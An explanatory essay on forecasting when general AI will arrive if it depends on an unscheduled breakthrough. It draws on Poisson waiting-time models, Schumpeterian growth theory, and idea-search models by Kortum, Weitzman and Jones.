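# Forecasting the arrival of general AI when it depends on discrete breakthroughs

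## What does it mean to forecast a breakthrough?

Artificial general intelligence, or general AI, is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. People have tried to forecast its arrival for about as long as the field has existed, and their forecasts rest on two different views of how it will arrive. Some expect AI to keep improving as it has so far, until some measured quantity is high enough. Others think that present methods lack something, and that general AI will not arrive until somebody discovers it. The second group needs a way to reason about when an unscheduled discovery will happen. Probability theory offers one, and economists have long applied it to inventions.

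### Trends and discoveries

A trend forecast extrapolates a measured quantity, such as computing power or a benchmark score, to a threshold. In a famous success, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in the first edition of their AI textbook, published in 1995. They extended the line and predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. They were right, as *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) points out. Forecasting only two years ahead made the task easier, but Russell and Norvig also had thirty years of ratings and a target on the same scale.

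METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours a human professional would need. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time of that length at about seven months from 2019 to 2025. In December 2025, METR's estimate for the model Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. Later models have exceeded that, but from that starting point a forty-hour working week is three doublings away, so the trend would reach it after 21 months, in the autumn of 2027. Sarma and colleagues add that the trend may be speeding up, and a doubling time of four months would move the date to the end of 2026. The forecaster can be wrong about the doubling time, or about whether task length means much,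 but can still calculate the remaining distance and update the trend with each new model.

A breakthrough is a single new idea that makes possible what more effort along existing lines would not. Steady progress is improvement through many small steps, smooth enough in total to extrapolate. Extrapolation can't predict when someone will make a breakthrough, because there are no intermediate stages to measure. Passing an important threshold does not in itself count as a breakthrough, since a system can reach one through steady progress.

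*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, gives the physicist Leo Szilard as an example of someone who foresaw a technology but could not say when it would arrive. Szilard was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions, and in 1939 he wrote a letter to warn the United States about nuclear weapons. He could not have known then that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. The example is slightly imperfect, because physicists had already discovered fission by 1939 and much of the six years went into political decisions and engineering. A forecaster of general AI who is still waiting for a discovery equivalent to fission knows less than Szilard did when he wrote the letter.

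### What the forecast is about

Much of the disagreement over dates comes from people forecasting different things. The definition of general AI above covers only capability. In its 2021 forecast, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, also requires that the programs do the work for no more money than a human would charge. Sarma and colleagues require less breadth, asking that AI do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

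The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Transformative AI is AI with an effect on the economy and society comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016, and forecasters often define it by something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Many of them assume that general AI would be enough to produce this effect. That may be true eventually, but the effect could come later than general AI itself, because a technology can take time to change the economy. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before the productivity gains appeared across the sector.

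If general AI lies at the end of a measured trend, new measurements narrow the range of dates when it could arrive, and a government or company can prepare for a particular stretch of years. Measurements of present systems narrow that range very little if general AI depends on a breakthrough, so planners have to prepare both for its arrival next year and for its arrival in the second half of the century.

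Sarma and colleagues call the dispute over whether scaling up present methods will suffice "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". They concede that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found in 2020 that no metric existed for overall progress toward human-level machine intelligence. Many more measurements exist now, but it is still unclear how scores on any of them relate to general intelligence.

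### The arrival rate and the waiting time

The simplest model of an event without a schedule has one number, the arrival rate λ. This is the chance per unit of time that the breakthrough happens, given that it has not happened yet. Statisticians also call it the hazard rate. Suppose λ is 5% a year.

A Poisson process models events that occur independently of one another at a given arrival rate, λ. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Poisson process* assume that the rate is the same at all times and that what happens in one interval does not affect what happens in any other that does not overlap it. They also assume that in a very short interval of length δ, the chance of one arrival is about λδ and the chance of two or more is negligible. Statisticians have used the model for radioactive decay, telephone calls and, in 1898, deaths from horse kicks in the Prussian army. A breakthrough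 needs to happen only once, so only the wait for the first arrival, T, matters.

The distribution of that wait follows in a few steps. Cut the next t years into n short slots. The chance that nothing arrives in a given slot is about 1 − λt/n, and because the slots are independent, the chance that nothing arrives in any of them is that number multiplied by itself n times. As the slots get shorter, the product approaches exp(−λt). The chance that the breakthrough has arrived by time t is whatever remains:

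P(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

This is the exponential distribution. At λ = 5% per year, the probability of the breakthrough within five years is 22.6% with yearly slots, 22.2% with monthly slots, and 22.1% with the formula. For a single year, the formula gives 4.9% rather than 5% because the rate applies only until the breakthrough happens, which could be partway through the year.

Suppose a forecaster makes the calculation in January 2027 and again in January 2037, with ten fruitless years in between.

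| | Formula | In January 2027 | In January 2037, still no breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 1/λ | 20 years (2047) | 20 years (2057) |
| Median wait | ln 2/λ | 13.9 years (late 2040) | 13.9 years (late 2050) |
| Chance within five years | 1 − exp(−5λ) | 22% | 22% |
| 5th percentile | −ln(0.95)/λ | 1 year (early 2028) | 1 year (early 2038) |
| 95th percentile | −ln(0.05)/λ | 60 years (late 2086) | 60 years (late 2096) |

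The mean wait is longer than the median because the small chance of a very long wait raises it. The breakthrough has a 63% chance of arriving before the mean date. There is a 5% chance that the wait is over within about a year and a 5% chance that it lasts more than sixty years.

The last column is correct, although it looks like a mistake. After ten years without success, the chance of waiting at least s more years is exp(−λ(10 + s)) / exp(−10λ) = exp(−λs), which is also the chance of waiting at least s years from the start. Such a waiting time is called memoryless because the time remaining does not depend on how long one has already waited.

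MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes* explains memorylessness with buses. If a bus's arrivals are memoryless, someone who has waited fifteen minutes can expect to wait as much longer as when they got to the stop. If the bus comes regularly every sixteen minutes, they know it will come within the next minute. If the bus often breaks down, the fifteen minutes suggest that the rest of the wait will be long. A trend forecast is like the regular bus, because the event gets nearer as time passes. A breakthrough whose arrival rate is unknown is like the bus that breaks down, because a long wait suggests that the rate is low.

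MIT OpenCourseWare also proves that the exponential is the only memoryless distribution in continuous time. Assuming a constant rate is therefore the same as assuming memorylessness, which is a strong assumption for research. It implies that ten years of failed attempts make success in the eleventh no more likely. In practice, failures rule out dead ends, tools improve, and the number of people looking changes, any of which can change λ.

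The model may nevertheless help explain an old complaint about AI forecasters. An analysis of past predictions found that they tended to place general AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Sarma and colleagues list this among the known biases, but caution that the dataset was small. It may well be a bias, but a forecaster who knew that λ was 5% a year would produce the same pattern. The mean wait would be twenty years every time, so the predicted date would slip by one year each year.

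Such a forecaster could not move the predicted date earlier. The median estimate for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Unless the shift came from differences between the samples, the respondents had either changed their minds about the rate of breakthroughs or were following a trend.

### A known rate without a date

Suppose the forecaster knows that the rate is 5% a year. The breakthrough is more likely to happen in the coming year than in any other single year, because it can happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened before then. The probability that it happens in the coming year is 4.9%, compared with 2.5% for the year that contains the median. The shortest period with a 90% probability of including the breakthrough starts now and lasts 46 years.

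So even a forecaster who knows the rate exactly cannot say when the breakthrough will come. She has nothing else to learn within the model, but the standard deviation of her forecast is still twenty years, equal to the mean wait.

A higher rate shortens the wait but leaves its relative spread unchanged. At λ = 10%, the 5th and 95th percentiles fall at half a year and 30 years; at λ = 1%, they fall at 5 and 300 years. The 95th percentile is about 58 times the 5th at every rate, because λ cancels out of the ratio. With the trend forecast, by contrast, a forecaster who knew the starting value, doubling time and threshold exactly would know the month of arrival.

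One outcome is not enough to judge such a forecast. Even if a forecaster with a median of 13.9 years has the correct model, there is a 20% chance that the breakthrough comes either within two years, which would make her look far too cautious, or after more than 45, which would make her look far too optimistic. She can only give a probability for each horizon, such as 22% within five years and 39% within ten.

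### Randomness and ignorance of the rate

Nobody knows that λ is 5%. Forecasters face both the randomness of the wait and their own ignorance of the rate. Distinguishing the two is useful because evidence can reduce only the ignorance.

Uncertainty about λ barely changes the near-term forecast but makes a very long wait much more likely. A forecaster might think λ is equally likely to be 1% or 9% a year, which averages 5%. She calculates her probabilities by applying the exponential formula at each rate and averaging the results. Her chance of a breakthrough in the next five years is 21%, almost the same as if she knew the rate was 5%, and her 5th percentile is still about one year. But her median is 19 years instead of 13.9, her chance of a breakthrough within fifty years is 69% instead of 92%, and her 95th percentile is 230 years instead of 60.

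Her forecast is not memoryless either. Ten fruitless years would shift her belief toward the lower rate, and her expected wait would lengthen.

The 2021 forecast from Open Philanthropy assumes a constant but unknown chance of success each year and spreads belief over the possible values. It describes the resulting probabilities as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances". Its preferred range for the chance of success in the first year of AI research, before any record of failure, is wide, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If these were known, constant annual rates, the median waits would be roughly 690 and 69 years.

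A discovery depends on details that an outsider cannot observe, such as who reads what, which experiment gets funding and which odd result somebody decides to follow up. The model treats these details as random. That randomness is irreducible only for someone who knows nothing but the rate. A researcher who already has the key result but has not published it would put λ far above 5% for the coming year. Atomic decay is different, because physicists hold that it is random and that no further information would help predict it.

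Most forecasters of general AI are in that position at best, and the example suggests how better evidence could help them. If the forecaster who was unsure whether the rate was 1% or 9% learned that it was 5%, her 95th percentile would fall from 230 years to 60, and learning more about the rate would not lower it further.

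## How do economic growth models turn random innovations into steady growth?

Since the late 1980s, economists have explained growth with models in which innovations follow a Poisson process. The popular background to the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics describes growth since the Industrial Revolution as "remarkably stable". Before then, isolated discoveries sometimes raised living standards, but growth always stopped eventually. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared half of the prize for a model in which each innovation arrives at random but the economy's average growth rate is stable. The average is reliable when it covers many innovations, but it doesn't help a forecaster predict when a particular one will arrive.

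### The model step by step

Aghion and Howitt's *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992) describes an economy with a fixed number of workers, N, of whom n do research and the rest work in manufacturing. Innovations arrive at rate λn, where λ is the arrival rate per researcher, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate. If λ is 0.0001 a year, 500 researchers produce the 5% annual arrival rate used in the earlier examples.

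In the basic model, each innovation multiplies productivity by the same factor γ, the innovation size. With γ = 1.1, productivity rises by 10% each time, and after k innovations it is γ^k times its starting value. In a 1989 working paper of the same title, Aghion and Howitt give the steam engine, the airplane and the computer as examples of innovations, but say that an innovation may also be just a new generation of an existing product.

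The arrival rate of innovations in this model depends on the number of people doing research now, n, and not on past research. The wait for the next innovation is therefore exponentially distributed as long as n stays constant. Knowledge accumulates only through successes, because each innovation builds on the productivity that earlier ones achieved. Aghion and Howitt keep λ the same after every innovation, which rules out ideas becoming harder to find.

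The number of researchers depends on what an innovation is worth. A successful innovator gets a patent and earns a monopoly profit of π a year until somebody else's innovation makes the product obsolete. Economists call this creative destruction, after Joseph Schumpeter. The chance that the monopoly still exists after t years is exp(−λnt), and at an interest rate r, a dollar received in t years is worth exp(−rt) dollars today. Multiplying π by both and adding up over all future years gives the value of the innovation:

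V = π / (r + λn)

At an interest rate of 5%, a permanent profit of $1 million a year is worth $20 million. If rivals' innovations arrive at a rate of 5% a year and the first one ends the profit, it is worth only $10 million.

A worker can earn a wage in manufacturing or try to make the next innovation. Trying is worth λV per year in expectation, so workers move between the two until the wage equals λV. In *The Schumpeterian Growth Paradigm*, Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2015) report that more people do research when λ, γ or the workforce is larger, and fewer do when interest rates are higher or monopoly profits are lower.

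The n in the formula for V is the amount of research that people expect after the innovation, so their expectations affect how much research they do today. In one case that Aghion and Howitt work out, people expect so much research to follow the next innovation that its profits would be small and short-lived. Nobody tries to make that innovation, so research stops and growth ends for good. The same economy, with the same λ and γ, could have grown steadily if people had expected something else.

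A forecaster using this model therefore has to predict research effort before calculating an arrival rate. Aghion and Howitt assume that everyone in their economy correctly foresees how wages, profits and research will change with each innovation, but still nobody can foresee when the next innovation will come or who will make it.

### Why the average hides the randomness

The average growth rate follows from counting innovations. We again divide t years into short slots of length δ, each with a chance λnδ of containing an innovation. The number of innovations per slot has mean λnδ and variance λnδ(1 − λnδ), which is close to λnδ when the slot is short. Because the slots are independent, their means and variances add, so the number of innovations in t years has mean and variance λnt.

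Every innovation adds ln γ to the logarithm of productivity. The rise in log productivity over t years is the number of innovations times ln γ, so:

mean = λnt·ln γ

variance = λnt·(ln γ)²

If the division of labour between research and manufacturing stays the same, output rises in proportion to productivity, and its average growth rate is λn·ln γ a year. Many combinations of innovation frequency and size give the same average. The two below both give about 2%.

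| | Frequent small innovations | Rare large innovations |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate | 20 a year | one every 50 years on average |
| Effect of each on output | raises it by 0.1% | multiplies it by e (about 2.7) |
| Expected number in 50 years | 1,000 | 1 |
| Mean rise in log output over 50 years | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation of that rise | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Chance of no innovation in a given year | practically zero | 98% |
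| Chance of no innovation in 50 years | practically zero | 37% |

In the first economy, output after 50 years is almost certain to be between 2.5 and 3 times its starting level. In the second, there is a 37% chance that output has not grown, a 37% chance that it is 2.7 times as high, an 18% chance that it is 7.4 times as high, and an 8% chance that it is at least 20 times as high. Growth averages 2% a year in both economies, so the average alone is not enough to tell them apart.

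The standard deviation divided by the mean is 1/√(λnt), which does not depend on γ. The steadiness of growth relative to its average therefore depends only on λnt, the expected number of innovations in the period. When that number is a hundred, the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean. It takes five years to reach a hundred expected innovations in the first economy and five thousand years in the second.

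Averaging across industries smooths growth in the same way. Suppose an economy has 10,000 equally important industries, each industry has one innovation every 50 years on average, and each innovation multiplies that industry's output by e. If the industries are independent and the economy's log output is the average of theirs, its rise over 50 years has a standard deviation of 0.01. Total growth is even steadier than in the economy with frequent small innovations. But any single industry still has a 37% chance of seeing no innovation in 50 years, which matters to someone waiting for a discovery in that industry, even though an economist forecasting total output can ignore it.

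Aghion and Howitt, however, wrote in 1989 that single breakthroughs affect the whole economy and that "the uncertainty of innovations does not average out across industries". In support, they cited statistical studies from the 1980s that found a substantial random element in the long-run trend of national output. That evidence fits their view but does not prove it, because changes in policy or in the supply of raw materials could also shift the trend permanently.

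They also considered an economy with both steady progress and innovations, where manufacturers become more productive with practice, at a rate of g for each manufacturing worker. Average growth becomes g(N − n) + λn·ln γ, but the variance stays the same because practice adds no randomness.

Suppose that practice raises output by 1% a year and that, once a century on average, an innovation multiplies output by e (about 2.7), which adds another 1% a year to long-run growth. Although innovations supply half of this economy's growth, about 61% of fifty-year periods contain none, and in those periods output grows smoothly at 1% a year. A trend forecast made from such a period would be accurate until the next innovation and then too low by a factor of 2.7.

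### How economists estimate the rate and the size

Average growth gives only the product of the arrival rate, λn, and ln γ. In principle, the variance of growth is enough to separate them, because the variance divided by the mean is ln γ, and the square of the mean divided by the variance is λn. If annual growth had a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of two percentage points, the formulas would give an average of one innovation a year, each worth about 2%.

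That estimate is too unreliable to take seriously, because growth also varies for reasons unrelated to innovation. Output never falls along the basic growth path of Aghion and Howitt's model, whereas real economies have recessions. Aghion and Howitt concede that the model's fluctuations give "a seriously incomplete story of the business cycle". Learning by doing creates another problem because it raises average growth without adding to the variance, which leaves three unknowns and only two equations.

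Data on firms are more useful because innovations show up in them. If every innovation displaces an existing producer, the rate at which producers lose their markets estimates the arrival rate of innovations. Suppose 10% of products pass to a new producer each year and this turnover accounts for growth of 2% a year. Then ln γ must be 0.2, so each innovation improves its product by about 22%. Aghion and colleagues list a positive correlation between turnover and growth among the model's testable predictions.

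Klette and Kortum (2002), in *Innovating Firms and Aggregate Innovation*, built a model that uses more of what economists know about firms. Each firm can own many products, and it takes over a product by improving on another firm's version. A firm closes when it loses its last product, so small firms close more often than large ones. The model also accounts for the link between research spending and patents, and explains why research as a share of revenue is largely unrelated to a firm's size. Lentz and Mortensen (2008), in *An Empirical Model of Growth Through Product Innovation*, extended the model to let firms differ from one another, estimated it using the value added, employment and wages of Danish firms, and reported a good fit.

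Patents add some information about innovation size. *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations* (Akcigit and Kerr, 2018) studies the 23,927 American firms that had employees and obtained at least one patent between 1982 and 1997. It distinguishes internal innovations, which improve a product the firm already owns, from external ones, which let the firm take over someone else's product. A patent counts as internal if at least half of its citations are to the firm's own earlier patents. External patents have more impact, as measured by the number of later citations from other firms.

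Akcigit and Kerr then simulated an economy of such firms and chose parameter values that made the simulated firms resemble the real ones, for instance in how growth and patenting vary with firm size. They attribute 19.8% of growth to internal innovations, 54.5% to external innovations by existing firms, and 25.7% to new firms. These percentages depend on the model as well as the data, because a citation shows that a later inventor built on a patent, but converting that into a productivity gain requires the model.

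All of these estimates rely on repeated events. Akcigit and Kerr had tens of thousands of patents a year and could assume that the next year's innovations would come from roughly the same distribution. A breakthrough that leads to general AI would be a single event without precedent, so there are no past cases of it in data on growth, firms' market gains and losses, or patent citations. The economy-wide rate of innovation is no substitute, because it covers every kind of improvement and forecasters can't infer from it how often this kind occurs. To estimate λ, a forecaster would have to borrow a rate from other inventions and argue that they are similar enough.

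### Models with a separate role for large innovations

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025), the winners received the prize "for having explained innovation-driven economic growth". *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025), on the blog Conversable Economist, says they fully deserved it but objects that this kind of growth "is not yet fully explained". The arrival of the largest innovations, for example, is not fully explained. Several economists have treated these innovations separately from ordinary improvements, but most of their work concerns what happens after a large innovation arrives.

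The other half of the 2025 prize went to the economic historian Joel Mokyr. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), he distinguished macroinventions, which are radical new ideas without clear precedent, from microinventions, the small steps that improve and adapt them. The first working steam engine was a macroinvention, and the many later changes that reduced its fuel consumption were microinventions. Mokyr thought both were necessary, because small improvements eventually run into diminishing returns without new radical ideas, and a radical idea has little practical use unless people improve it.

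Of these categories, the macroinvention is closest to what AI forecasters mean by a breakthrough, but Mokyr gives no rate for it. He argued that economic incentives explain microinventions fairly well, but that macroinventions owe much more to luck and individual genius. His later work explains why some periods made more of their breakthroughs than others. According to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, Mokyr holds that earlier innovations did not lead to a continuing stream of refinements and new uses, which required knowing why a technique worked as well as how to carry it out. Better scientific understanding probably makes macroinventions more likely too, but this does not establish how large the effect is.

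Other economists study general purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in a paper that first circulated in 1992. A general purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that makes innovation in those industries more productive. In their model, better electric motors give manufacturers more reason to redesign their factories, and redesigned factories increase the demand for better motors. Motor makers and manufacturers each ignore the benefit to the other, so both invest too little. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that somebody has already invented the technology, and they explain how fast it then improves and spreads.

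Helpman and Trajtenberg, in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, model a succession of these technologies. Each new one is of little use until firms have developed enough components and equipment to go with it. In the first phase, firms put resources into developing these, and output grows slowly or even falls. Growth picks up only in the second phase, once enough of them exist. Helpman and Trajtenberg compare this pattern with the productivity record of electrification. Their model explains the delay between a breakthrough and its economic effect, so it is relevant to the gap between general AI and transformative AI. It doesn't predict when a breakthrough will happen, because they assume when each new technology arrives.

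A rate for such technologies would also be hard to estimate from history. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, call electricity and information technology perhaps the two most important so far, and even these two differed. Electrification spread more widely, while information technology seemed more revolutionary and came with a stronger productivity slowdown.

Akcigit and Kerr explain part of the arrival rate. Firms in their model choose how much to spend on external research, which determines how often external innovations arrive. Each external innovation has a fixed probability θ of being a major advance, which produces a large jump in quality and starts a new wave of smaller follow-on innovations. If external innovations arrive at rate x, major advances arrive at rate θx, so firms that spend enough to double x also double the rate of major advances.

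In this model, a firm cannot choose which product its external research will improve, and luck determines whether an innovation is major. Firms' decisions explain the number of attempts, but θ, the chance that a successful attempt produces a major innovation, is an assumption. Akcigit and Kerr can choose a value for θ that fits their data because major innovations, as they define them, are common. They give the transistor and the mapping of the human genome as examples, but add that a major innovation need not be so profound. When they compare firms of different sizes, they look at the most-cited tenth of patents in each technology and year. For 1997, that is nearly 8,000 of the roughly 77,000 patents in their source data.

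## Why do some ideas take so much longer to find than others?

Akcigit and Kerr had to assume a value for θ, the chance that a successful attempt produces a major innovation. Other economists have tried to explain where such a chance comes from by treating research as a search, in which researchers try one candidate idea after another and most candidates fail. If they try d candidates a year and each has a chance p of being the breakthrough, the arrival rate is:

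λ = d·p

The 5% rate from the earlier examples could come from fifty attempts a year that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, or from fifty million that each have a one-in-a-billion chance. An idea can take a long time to find because few people are looking for it or because p, the chance that a given attempt succeeds, is tiny. Search models are mostly about p.

### Only the best idea counts

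In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) tried to explain why American research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In Aghion and Howitt's model, six times as many researchers would make six times as many innovations. In Kortum's model, each idea is a technique for making some product, with its quality drawn at random from a probability distribution. Producers use only the best technique, so a new one is used only if it is better than every earlier technique for that product.

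An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), shows how often a draw beats all the previous ones. If draws come independently from the same continuous distribution, the best of the first K is equally likely to be any of them. The Kth draw therefore has a 1/K chance of being a record, whatever the shape of the distribution. The expected number of records in K draws is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, or about ln K + 0.58, which is 7.5 for the first thousand draws and only 14.4 for the first million.

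A constant number of researchers will therefore set records less and less often, and research effort must grow exponentially to keep records coming at a steady pace. This is how Kortum explains why patenting stayed flat while research grew.

Steady economic growth also requires each record to beat the previous one by the same percentage on average. Kortum proved that this happens only with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−β). A lower β means a thicker tail, so very good ideas are more common. If a draw beats the current best, it has a 2^(−β) chance of being at least twice as good, however good the current best is. Doubling the quality of the best idea takes about 2^β times as many draws.

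*Innovation as a search process*, a note that fits Kortum's idea into a model like Aghion and Howitt's, shows that if researchers keep sampling the same distribution, the arrival rate of improvements falls toward zero as the best technique gets better. The note restores a constant rate by assuming that researchers learn from each success, so that the whole distribution moves up in proportion to the best technique so far. Anyone who assumes a constant λ for a series of innovations is therefore assuming that learning, or growth in research effort, exactly offsets the increasing difficulty.

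### The wait for the next record

Suppose researchers have made K draws and will make M more. There will be no new record if the best of all K + M draws is among the first K. Since the best is equally likely to be any of them:

P(no record in the next M draws) = K / (K + M)

After K draws, the chance that the next M contain no record is K/(K + M). After a thousand draws, for example, there is a 50% chance that the next thousand contain no record, a 10% chance that the next 9,000 contain none, and a 1% chance that the next 99,000 contain none. The expected wait is the sum of these chances over M = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is 1 + K/(K + 1) + K/(K + 2) + …. This sum grows without limit, so the expected wait for the next record is infinite, even though the median wait is only about K draws and a record is certain to come eventually.

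The wait in years depends on how quickly the draws accumulate. If a field has made the same number of draws every year for seventy years, there is a 50% chance that it sets no record in the next seventy, and the expected wait in years is infinite too. But if the cumulative number of draws grows by 5% a year, K draws become K·exp(0.05t) after t years, and the chance of no record by then is exp(−0.05t). This is the same memoryless wait as in the earlier examples, with λ = 5%. Growth in research effort can therefore keep the arrival rate constant even as the search gets harder, but only while the growth continues.

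### How good is the best idea so far?

These probabilities apply to someone who knows how many draws there have been but not how the best one compares with what remains undiscovered. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, which appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2023, proves a theorem that relates the two. Write F̄(x) for the chance that a draw exceeds x, and Z for the best of K independent draws. For any continuous distribution in which F̄ falls steadily as x rises, as K gets large:

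P(K·F̄(Z) ≥ m) → exp(−m)

The proof starts with the best draw, Z, which is no higher than x exactly when all K draws are. This has probability (1 − F̄(x))^K. Because F̄ falls as x rises, K·F̄(Z) is at least m exactly when Z is no higher than the point where F̄ equals m/K. Replacing F̄(x) with m/K gives a probability of (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches exp(−m) as K grows, just as the chance of no arrival did when we cut time into ever shorter slots.

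After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the current best is about ε/K, where ε is an exponentially distributed random number with a mean of 1. If ε is known, the expected wait for the next record is finite, at K/ε draws. When ε is 0.1, the current best is unusually good for the number of draws made, and the next record will take another 10K draws on average. When ε is 3, it will take only a third of K. The average wait across all values of ε is infinite because there is a small chance that the best idea so far is so good that hardly anything can beat it.

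### The wait for an idea that is good enough

The next record might be only slightly better than the last one. Suppose instead that general AI needs a single idea whose quality is above some threshold x. Each draw has a chance F̄(x) of being good enough, so the search takes 1/F̄(x) draws on average. If the draws are independent, this chance stays the same however many have failed. With a constant number of draws a year, λ is again constant.

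But F̄(x) is extremely sensitive to x. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, gives an example in which the quality of ideas follows a standard normal distribution. On average, it takes two draws to find an idea better than 0, about six to find one better than 1, and more than three million to find one better than 5.

With an exponential tail, F̄(x) = exp(−x), a threshold of 20 takes about 485 million draws on average, and a threshold of 23 takes 9.7 billion, twenty times as many. If the cumulative number of draws grows by 5% a year, it takes 60 years to grow twentyfold. If the number of draws per year never changed, a search that would take ten years at a threshold of 20 would take two hundred at a threshold of 23.

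The effect of raising the threshold by 15% depends on the tail of the distribution. In each row below, reaching the original threshold takes 485 million draws on average.

| Tail | Increase in draws needed | Years added if cumulative draws grow 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, β = 2 | 1.3 times | 6 |
| Exponential | 20 times | 60 |
| Normal | 300 times | 114 |

Nobody knows where general AI lies in the tail, or what kind of tail it is. Researchers have no agreed scale for the quality of ideas about AI. Even if a forecaster knew that the tail was exponential, but could only place the threshold between 17 and 23, their forecast would have a range of 120 years before allowing for luck.

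Luck also adds a lot of uncertainty. Even if a forecaster knew the threshold exactly, the 95th percentile of the number of draws needed would be 58 times the 5th, as with any exponential distribution. Measured from the start of the search, those percentiles are 81 years apart if cumulative draws grow 5% a year, and about 20 years apart if they grow 20% a year.

### New ideas from old ones

An idea can also take a long time to find because its components don't exist yet. Jones gives the example of the smartphone, which nobody could have invented before the telephone, radio and semiconductors. Until all three existed, its arrival rate was zero, however many people might have wanted one.

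In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) modelled new ideas as combinations of existing ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones. He gave the example of Thomas Edison, who combined thousands of filament materials with the rest of his light bulb apparatus before one worked. The light bulb then became a component of later inventions, such as the desk lamp and the headlight.

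*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* calculates how fast ideas accumulate when new ones come from combining pairs of old ones. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of pairs are useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untried pairs, which yield about 61 more. The number of ideas grows slowly for a few rounds and then very quickly. By the sixth round there are 153 million new pairs to test. If each test cost $1 million, the entire US economy of 2020 could have paid for only 21 million of them.

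From then on, the number of possible ideas no longer matters, because there are always more than anyone can test. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones. In his model, that capacity depends on the resources society puts into research.

Jones combined Weitzman's idea with Kortum's. If a recipe can include or leave out each of J ingredients, there are 2^J possible recipes, and the quality of each one is a random draw. The theorem shows how the best recipe improves as the number of draws grows:

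- With a Pareto tail, the best of K draws grows in proportion to K^(1/β). If K grows at a constant percentage rate, so does the best idea. This is Kortum's result.
- With an exponential tail, the best of K draws grows only in proportion to ln K. If K grows at a constant percentage rate, the best idea improves by the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage.
- If K = 2^J, then ln K is proportional to J. If the number of ingredients grows at a constant percentage rate, so does the best idea, even though the tail is exponential.

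Kortum needed a Pareto distribution because the number of draws in his model grew too slowly for a thinner tail to produce steady growth. The number of combinations grows so fast that common thin-tailed distributions, including the normal, are enough to produce it. But Jones shows that growth keeps accelerating if the logarithm of quality is normally distributed, and that it fades if the tail is much thinner than the normal's.

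This can change a forecast date by decades. In the example with the exponential tail, where draws grew 5% a year, raising the threshold from 20 to 23 added 60 years. If the number of ingredients grows 5% a year instead, and researchers evaluate every combination, the same increase raises the number of ingredients they need from about 29 to 33, which adds less than three years.

Probably no one can evaluate combinations at that pace. Just 266 ingredients give about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that Jones's result depends on sorting through them without using any resources and doing research only on the promising ones. If every combination took resources to test, the number of tests could grow only as fast as the research budget, and progress would slow. Jones replies that chess players also find good moves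 among a rapidly growing number of possibilities, and that perhaps only the good ideas take much time.

Patents offer a way to compare the two models. When research grows at a constant rate, Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of patents, while Jones's predicts a growing one because its improvements are small and sustaining growth takes more and more of them. Jones counts 390,000 US patents in 2019, far more than when Kortum was writing, and reports that even the number of "breakthrough patents" outside computing and electronics has grown by 2% a year since 1950. He thinks this evidence fits his own model better, but warns that the meaning of a patent has changed. Also, more than half of the 2019 patents were of foreign origin, whereas Kortum deliberately counted only domestic ones.

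### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much research it takes to sustain progress. They calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That number grew by a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while the number of researchers needed to sustain that growth rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or between 6% and 7% a year. They also studied crops, diseases and individual firms. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that the number of researchers rose almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans. For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues concluded that research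 effort must double every 13 years to keep growth constant. That is a little over 5% a year, close to the growth in draws assumed above.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that Bloom et al.'s result depends on what counts as one idea. If each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, it rose 64,197-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. They also object that Bloom et al. measure progress inconsistently, using percentages for chips and crops but years of life saved for medicine.

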